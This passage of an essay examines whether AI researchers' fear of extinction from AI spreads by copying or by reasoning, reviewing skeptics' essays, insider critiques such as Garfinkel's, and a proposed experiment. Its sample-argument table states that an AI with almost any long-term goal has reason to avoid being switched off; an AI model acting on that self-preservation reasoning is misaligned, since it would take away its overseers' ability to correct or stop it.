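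Someone weighing the arguments can partly correct for a lopsided search. If she knows that ten people looked for arguments on one side and one person on the other, she should be less impressed that the first side found more. Researchers could also measure the bias by paying a capable team to spend a year building the best case against AI risk, then showing it to people who believe in the risk. If careful believers became much less worried, the search had been lopsided. Researchers would also need to test skeptics with the best case for AI risk, because those arguments don't circulate in a department where everybody laughs at the idea.

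### The missing experiment

A proper test would give believers and skeptics the same material. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) offers a model from political psychology. The researchers disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists or no group in particular are more rigid, but they agreed to define rigidity as how little people update on evidence. They registered their plans in advance and applied the same measure to all 6,181 participants across two studies.

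For AI risk, each participant would read one argument for the danger and one against it. Chance would decide whether each was strong or weak, and whether its author was an insider at an AI company or an outsider. The strong and weak versions should reach the same conclusion in about the same number of words, for example:

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. | AI systems will resist being switched off, because everything intelligent is afraid of death. |
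| AI is not very dangerous | Developers will see small failures long before a system could cause a disaster, and will lose customers unless they fix the causes. | Computers only do what we program them to do, so they can't act against us. |

Believers and skeptics would have to agree on how to grade the arguments before anyone took part, perhaps by taking an argument that both sides respect and removing a step to make a weaker version. The attributions should also be true. The researchers could find a passage that both an insider and an outsider endorse, and then mention only one of them.

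Participants would give a probability for the same disaster before and after reading. They should also grade each argument and identify its weakest step, because people who have known an argument for years won't change their estimate. Someone who reasons should grade the strong version above the weak one, even when the conclusion is unwelcome. Someone who copies prestigious people should grade by the author. A partisan would accept both versions of an argument for their own side and reject both versions of an argument against it, whoever wrote them. The grades would distinguish copiers from partisans, who look much alike in a debate.

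If skeptics are right that worried researchers mostly copy, believers should distinguish between strong and weak arguments much less than skeptics do. Detecting this would take a large experiment. If 400 believers and 400 skeptics were asked simply whether each argument is convincing, the gap between strong and weak arguments could differ between the two groups by up to 14 percentage points by chance. The believers could come from the signers of the July letter, and the skeptics from the many respondents to AI Impacts' surveys who put the risk at 1% or less.

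## What evidence the skeptics' accounts supply

Nobody has run such an experiment, so for now the claim that worried researchers copy one another rests on what skeptics have written about them. Most of these skeptics also argue that the danger is imaginary, or that AI companies profit from talk of it. Their essays are evidence of copying only where they report how the belief passed from one person to another.

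### Coxon's colleagues and the Berkeley scene

Bryan Cantrill's essay on The Observation Deck opens with a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends went into a packed computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading and that everyone had to eject their floppy disks. The students, who were writing term papers, yanked out cables, switched off machines and ran from the room. When the pranksters confessed, some students refused to believe them. Cantrill concludes that when experts sow fear, it spreads much more readily than any evidence that follows.

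Those students did copy. They couldn't check for a virus themselves, so they relied on people who seemed to know. But in that story the fear passed from apparent experts to laypeople, and the pranksters were never afraid. Cantrill, by contrast, claims that Jacob Coxon, an expert, caught his fear from others.

He supports that claim only by inferring that, since the fear is widespread, Coxon "likely" has it because he heard it from someone else. Coxon very probably did hear it from someone else, but so would almost anyone in his job, whether they then copied the belief, weighed the arguments or were frightened by a new model.

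Cantrill makes a stronger point when he notes that Coxon mentions attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons but is an expert on neither. Coxon has to take other people's word for those steps. Any argument that spans several fields requires relying on others in this way, and Cantrill, who builds computers, does the same when he judges how soon robots could do what the scenarios require.

In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) describes the people an AI researcher might hear fears about AI from. He traces the loudest warnings to the rationalists, a 25-year-old internet subculture that prides itself on clear thinking. Its alumni, he writes, staff the AI labs, the safety institutes and the foundations that decide what "AI safety" means. He calls them "a social scene" in which friendships, funding and romantic relationships overlap, and he doesn't think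 they conspire.

Duncan also describes how people enter the scene. Some came through a Harry Potter fan fiction. Raymond Arnold discovered the rationalists as a young adult, became one of their main organizers, and by 2025 put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%. That December, nearly 500 people, including employees of organizations that build AI or try to contain it, came to a winter gathering that Arnold had started years earlier.

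Readers can check much of this, because Duncan gives names, dates and links. He makes a good case that many of the people warning about AI risk know one another well. But Arnold's history would look the same if he had spent those years being convinced by arguments he read. Someone who joins a subculture because he loved its fiction was also probably already similar to its members.

According to the summary that 虎嗅网 printed with its Chinese translation of the essay, the people who evaluate AI and the people they evaluate belong to one circle of 40 to 50 acquaintances. Counting all 50 as one person would remove at most 49 of the more than 1,100 signatures on the staff letter of July 2026. The circle matters far more if the other signers followed it without checking, but evidence about who knows whom can't show whether they did. The summary's proposed remedies are compulsory disclosure of interests,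 independent replication and outside oversight, which would be sensible even if nobody had copied their beliefs from anyone else.

### Bubbles, earlier prophecies and a conference

Nathan Hamiel, who writes the technology blog Perilous Tech, offers a more psychological explanation in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026). He says that films about killer robots make extinction feel likely, and that worried people live in bubbles where they keep meeting more worried people. He adds that people with a following cater to it, which he calls audience capture. As evidence, he cites the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Evan Hubinger's past work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Because of that work, Hamiel finds Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% unsurprising.

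Hubinger's old job is evidence about contact. It would count towards copying if he had arrived at MIRI unworried, but people who apply to an institute devoted to AI risk are usually worried already. Audience capture would be easier to test, because posts show dates and follower counts. If Hamiel is right, writers should become more alarming as their audiences grow, and more so than equally worried people who have no readers, but he doesn't make that comparison.

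Hamiel also advises readers to ask anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen. This question comes close to testing whether someone has weighed the arguments, and the new engineer who picked up her fear at lunch couldn't answer it. Hamiel reports that such people "never have any specifics", but he doesn't describe asking anyone. Samuel Marks of Anthropic gave his reasons in public about six hours after Coxon's post. A person can also lack specifics without having copied the belief. A beginner can have good reason to expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which move will beat him. The two sides disagree about whether a superintelligence would be like that champion, but a person who makes the comparison has at least given a reason.

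Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) gives the fullest model of how such beliefs spread. In his account, intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound given its assumptions. Some of them then use looser arguments to describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists retell the story in "a long game of telephone" that loses the qualifications. After 20 or 30 years without a disaster, most people lose interest.

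His evidence is a century of such predictions. He quotes politicians of 1932 who expected the next war to wipe out civilization, then cites later fears about cobalt bombs, overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and global warming. The slogan about half of AI researchers lost its qualifications in much the way he describes, although its versions weren't each copied from the one before. The model is plausible as a theory of how the public hears about a danger.

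Landau-Taylor's account offers less evidence about experts. He writes that some of the intellectuals come to feel the end is near partly because of ideology and psychological pressure. That would weaken their testimony, but he gives no example of it happening to anyone. His history also gives a large role to common exposure. In his account, popular fear of technological doom began right after the First World War and fear of AI took off after ChatGPT, whereas 19th-century intellectuals talked for years about coal running out and frightened hardly anyone else.

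The failed predictions are weak evidence about whether beliefs spread by copying. People can reason their way to a false prediction, as many readers of *The Limits to Growth* may have done. The list also contains dangers that people removed after hearing the warnings. Landau-Taylor himself says that most wealthy countries mandated cleaner industry in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. People who lose faith in a prophecy because its dates pass without disaster are also responding to evidence, though slowly.

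In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio describes what he observed at a conference on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and in policy discussions he took part in. He found the participants sincere and well-meaning. In the policy discussions, people who raised a doubt would apologize and insist they weren't skeptics. Everyone used the same policy vocabulary, and anyone who used different terms marked themselves as an outsider.

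By Salvaggio's own account, though, people developed this vocabulary so that those who expect powerful AI could work with those who don't. Someone who uses it may therefore not hold the belief. The apologies are more revealing, because if doubters keep quiet, a newcomer will overestimate how many people agree and may then copy a consensus that is partly imaginary. But people can also feel pressure to hide their fear, as Coxon complained in the post that *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes.

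Salvaggio also describes a presenter who suggested that AI was disrupting the market less than expected, then answered questions as if it were causing immense economic upheaval. This is the closest any skeptic comes to showing someone ignoring evidence. But the presenter was discussing the economy, not extinction, and may have accepted the questions' premise out of politeness without believing it.

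### Pinker's exchange with Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker, probably the best-known skeptic of AI risk, argues in this exchange about whether the danger is real rather than how belief in it spreads. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the extinction scenarios preposterous. He argues, among other things, that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The subtitle of his longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), lists intelligence, consciousness, altruism and rationality as its subjects.

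Scott Alexander accused Steven Pinker of saying, or of promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male and that they can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker answered that he attacks ideas and not people. Even if Alexander is right, these remarks describe the sort of person who worries and don't explain how worry spreads from one person to another. A skeptic who thinks the arguments are bad doesn't need to claim that the belief spreads by copying, since people can accept bad arguments after thinking about them at length.

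### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

The closest thing to academic fieldwork is a study that Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues began at Princeton in 2022. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself. They looked at online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. The article opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends her free time reading safety papers on the community's forums. Ahmed and colleagues say her path closely resembles a real one.

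In an interview for Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described a shared canon of blogs and books, and researchers who post work without peer review and quickly build on one another's posts. On a Tech Policy Press podcast, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she said that forum users sometimes advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much AI safety work.

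If outsiders can't see such links, they may mistake one group's opinion for several. A shared canon can also pass the same error to many people. But the canon consists of book-length arguments, so its readers encounter reasons as well as conclusions. Ahmed would have had to test these readers to find out whether they weigh those reasons, and that wasn't the aim of the study. She would also have needed to compare the field with another, since climate scientists have standard texts, career advice and regular funders too.

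Two of her observations are hard to explain by contagion. She has met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas, so people can have close contact with it without adopting every belief. She also says that many skeptics on the edge of the community suddenly became very concerned when ChatGPT came out, which suggests that they were reacting to the same event rather than to one another.

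A second project by the same group, announced by Princeton CITP alongside this one, examines how people who work on alignment spend their time. Ahmed says the group asked them how they know they are making progress. Someone who had merely copied the field's goals would probably find that hard to answer, so the replies could be more useful for detecting copying than evidence about forums or prizes.

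### The accounts against the four traces

In the table below, "asserted" means that an author claims to see the trace but gives no example, "anecdote" means that the author gives at least one example, and "data" would mean a count that includes cases both for and against the claim. The grades are generous because they count examples that involve other fears or people outside the AI companies.

| Account | Shared phrasing | Clustered figures | Timing of contact and belief | Response to arguments |
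|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantrill, The Observation Deck | none | none | asserted | anecdote |
| Duncan | none | none | anecdote | none |
| Hamiel | asserted | none | anecdote | asserted |
| Palladium | anecdote | none | anecdote | anecdote |
| Salvaggio | anecdote | asserted | none | anecdote |
| Pinker | none | none | none | none |
| Ahmed and colleagues | anecdote | asserted | anecdote | asserted |

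(Salvaggio's clustered figure is a date. He complains that everyone expects general AI in six to ten years. Ahmed's team treat forecasting as one way the community passes on its ideas.)

No account is marked "data" in any column. The anecdotes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the critics could choose which ones to report. If only 2% of a community of 1,000 people had copied their belief, that would still be 20 people, and a critic looking for one of them would probably succeed. The critic would also succeed if 80% had copied, so finding an example hardly helps us decide between 2% and 80%. A critic who picked 50 members at random and reported on all of them would give us much better evidence, even without any statistics.

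### The separate charge of commercial motive

Several of these authors also say that AI companies spread the fear because they profit from it. Hamiel calls it a "human extinction humble brag", since a product powerful enough to kill everyone must be worth investing in. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) accuses a handful of companies of using the fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. Ball argues in the Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the story on a public it had "groomed for years" to accept it.

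A person who warns of extinction only to raise money hasn't copied the belief from anyone, because they don't hold it. The charge of insincere motives and the charge of copying can therefore both be true of a company, if cynical executives frighten sincere employees, but hardly of the same person at the same time. Ball comes closest to combining the two when he suggests that the tech giants now seem to believe their own myth. A company can also profit from a fear that is sincere and even correct, as locksmiths profit from the fear of burglary.

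The two charges imply different behavior. If the warnings were marketing, insiders should sound calmer in private than in public, and should stop warning once they have nothing to sell. Insiders who had copied the belief would be just as frightened in private, and would stay frightened after leaving.

Coxon reported more fear in private than in public. By Duncan's own account, he also resigned two months before his equity vested, forfeiting it. Alexander adds that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million. Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity but no evidence against copying, because somebody who had absorbed the fear from colleagues might give up just as much money.

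Alexander's other replies to the motive charge also count against a commercial origin for belief in AI risk, but not against a social one. He points to the worried academics in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, who had no shares to promote but could still copy one another, and to Dario Amodei's 2013 debate with Yudkowsky.

### The skeptics' best case

An outsider can't read the private messages of Anthropic's staff or randomly assign them new office mates. The skeptics' lack of data shouldn't count against them, since we would expect roughly the same lack whether copying is common or rare. But essays and forum posts are public, so anyone could search them for repeated errors, one possible trace of copying. Outsiders can also meet the people who build frontier AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the writer Jasmine Sun says she documents their beliefs by going to their parties and interviewing members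 of every faction.

Skeptics can also argue that copying is likely even without direct evidence of it. People take most of their opinions from those around them, and AI safety researchers live, work and socialize together to an unusual degree. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how they built their own intellectual ecosystem, which avoided some of academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

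Close ties within the community are a good reason to doubt that its members' judgments are independent. They are a weaker reason to think members copied rather than reasoned together, because close friends pass on arguments as well as conclusions. Suppose that a member of a close-knit group is twice as likely as a member of a scattered one to hear that a colleague is worried, and also twice as likely to hear why. The close ties then don't change the odds between copying and shared reasoning. Skeptics could reply that friends pass on far more conclusions than arguments, because a conclusion takes five seconds to pass on and an argument takes an hour. They may well be right. Counting how often people in the community's public forums give reasons when they express worry would be a first step toward finding out.

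The best support for the skeptics comes from inside the community. In June 2022, soon after Yudkowsky began writing as if humanity were almost certainly doomed, Ben Garfinkel posted *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that a decent number of people were more frightened than they needed to be. He suspected that they were deferring too much to a few prominent thinkers, either directly or through "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who are also deferring. He worried most about newcomers, who may not know how much opinions in the field differ.

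Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, and called even that extremely high. But he argued that Yudkowsky's record didn't justify special trust. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel acknowledges that he cherry-picked these examples and that Yudkowsky himself warns against excessive deference.

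Other insiders have been blunter about the problem. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some may even notice that they are confused and believe the conclusions anyway, which is a clear case of copying. After visiting the San Francisco Bay Area, a blogger called quadratic reciprocity thought that prominent safety researchers' beliefs might be less well-founded than expected, and that the community treated some people like the "popular kids" at school.

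These witnesses knew the community and had no obvious interest in discrediting it, so their accounts deserve more weight than a hostile essayist's. But none of them counted anything. Garfinkel mentions "some anecdotes I found worrisome" without recounting them, and the warning about reading groups describes what may happen but includes no estimate of how often it does. A community where people worry publicly about deference may also defer less than one where nobody raises the subject.

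### Replies to the copying charge

A fellow researcher replied to Garfinkel in the comments that people can defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas deserve attention without adopting his probability. This helps explain how his writing could influence so many people who disagree with him about the odds. If Palladium is right that Yudkowsky inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amodei to start AI companies, they took from him the idea that superintelligence might come soon and drew a conclusion he finds appalling.

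The same commenter argued that the effective altruism community had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade, and that this supported Yudkowsky more than Garfinkel's examples counted against him. But if people moved because they deferred to Yudkowsky, their movement adds little evidence beyond his own opinion. Garfinkel replied that he wasn't convinced. He later wrote that in a second version of the post he would either argue more openly for his advice on deference or leave it out.

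Insiders also disagree with one another more than we would expect if the belief spread by simple contagion. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts for their own view of the problem and told them to avoid deferring to others as far as possible. They dissented from the standard views more than the interviewer had expected. Garfinkel, too, knew Yudkowsky's arguments well and reached a very different estimate.

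Dissent of this kind is strong evidence that people aren't copying all their views from one leader, but weaker evidence that they aren't copying the basic worry, which most of these dissenters share. The interviewer also told the experts not to defer, which suggests the interviewer thought they might otherwise have done so. An interview without that instruction would show what they normally say.

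A small Californian scene can't easily explain the worry among thousands of survey respondents, most of whom had probably never attended its gatherings. Some may have picked it up from the scene's books or from colleagues who had read them. To support that explanation, a skeptic would need to show that respondents with some link to the scene are more worried than similar researchers without one. Even if all the respondents reasoned carefully, Nuño Sempere's point about which arguments people look for would still apply.

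### The same tests applied to the skeptics

If shared words and close timing were enough to show copying, they would show it among the skeptics too. Musk, who runs an AI company, called the whole affair a "psy-op" (a psychological operation, meant to manipulate people) at 05:32 universal time on 10 September. About 17 hours later, Jim Stewartson published *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026), whose subtitle refers to "unrelenting psyops". The order fits copying, but Stewartson's newsletter, MindWar, is about psychological warfare, so he might well have chosen the word on his own. If he would have used it with probability 0.8 after reading Musk and 0.5 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is only 1.6.

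Other shared references are equally weak evidence of copying. Salvaggio and Landau-Taylor both trace robot stories back to *R.U.R.*, but that 1920 play gave us the word "robot", so anyone looking for an early example would find it. Hamiel and Pinker both ridicule the paperclip machine. Many critics call the warnings marketing, but Coxon had put that word in front of all of them by denying that his post was a marketing stunt. Moodie (2026), in *The Normalization of Insanity*, attacks "Doom Marketing" in an essay whose title accuses billionaires of gambling with human survival, much like Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives".

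Skeptics also make mistakes that could serve as markers of copying:

- Cantrill attributes the figure of more than 10% to Coxon as well as Hubinger, probably by accident, since it comes from Hubinger's post.
- Moodie attributes a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade" to leading AI executives, which seems to join Hubinger's number to Coxon's deadline.
- Landau-Taylor calls Clement Attlee prime minister in a debate of 1932, 13 years too early.
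- Pinker implies that *AI 2027* gives 2027 as the most likely year of extinction.

Pinker's mistake is an example of Landau-Taylor's game of telephone. The phrase he quotes, "modal (most likely) year", refers in the original to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In the passage he quotes a few lines earlier, humanity dies in mid-2030. If other skeptics now write that Alexander predicted the end of the world for 2027, they probably got it from Pinker. Cantrill's slip doesn't seem to have spread in this way. Hamiel, Duncan and Ball all wrote after him and credit the figure to Hubinger alone, which is weak evidence that they didn't take it from Cantrill.

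Probabilities are even less useful as evidence about the skeptics than about the worried. Few of these skeptics give one, and people who consider the risk tiny have hardly any round numbers to choose from. In the earlier rounding example, 41% of people would answer 0% or 1%, and about six in ten of those would choose 1% without having heard anyone else's figure. So if two skeptics both say 1%, that is almost no evidence of whether they talked.

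Cantrill, Hamiel and Duncan published on 13, 15 and 16 September, and Hamiel recommended another skeptic's article in his opening lines. If this pattern showed that the insiders had copied their fear from one another, it would also show that the skeptics had copied their doubt. The better explanation for both groups is that they had a reason to repeat what they already thought. Cantrill had given a talk on the limits of intelligence in 2023, and Hamiel had mocked the "humble brag" in 2024, before Coxon's thread prompted them to make their case again.

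Skeptics have close ties of their own. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue on AI and power, and one of its editors, Jenna Burrell, told Tech Policy Press that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Some had struggled to publish elsewhere, and the editors wanted a more supportive process. Émile Torres, another contributor, spent ten years in the movement the issue criticizes and now works among its critics. Torres may have changed sides because of arguments or because of new colleagues, and we would need the same evidence to tell which as we would for someone who moved the other way.

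Skeptics' responses to evidence are easier to examine because some skeptics made predictions. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) says that Pinker doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and was wrong each time. The 2022 dispute was about whether larger models would stop failing at problems such as adding one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Salvaggio wrote in 2025 that apparent improvements in AI were often tricks of presentation. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem takes more than better presentation, so a skeptic who relied on Salvaggio's premise should now be at least somewhat more worried.

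Pinker could reasonably keep his conclusion if it rests mainly on other premises, such as the need for experiments. His critics also chose which predictions to quote, as Garfinkel did with Yudkowsky's. Pinker and Yudkowsky both seem to have kept their views of the danger after some of their forecasts failed. That may be stubbornness, but it probably isn't copying, since both had been making their own arguments for years.
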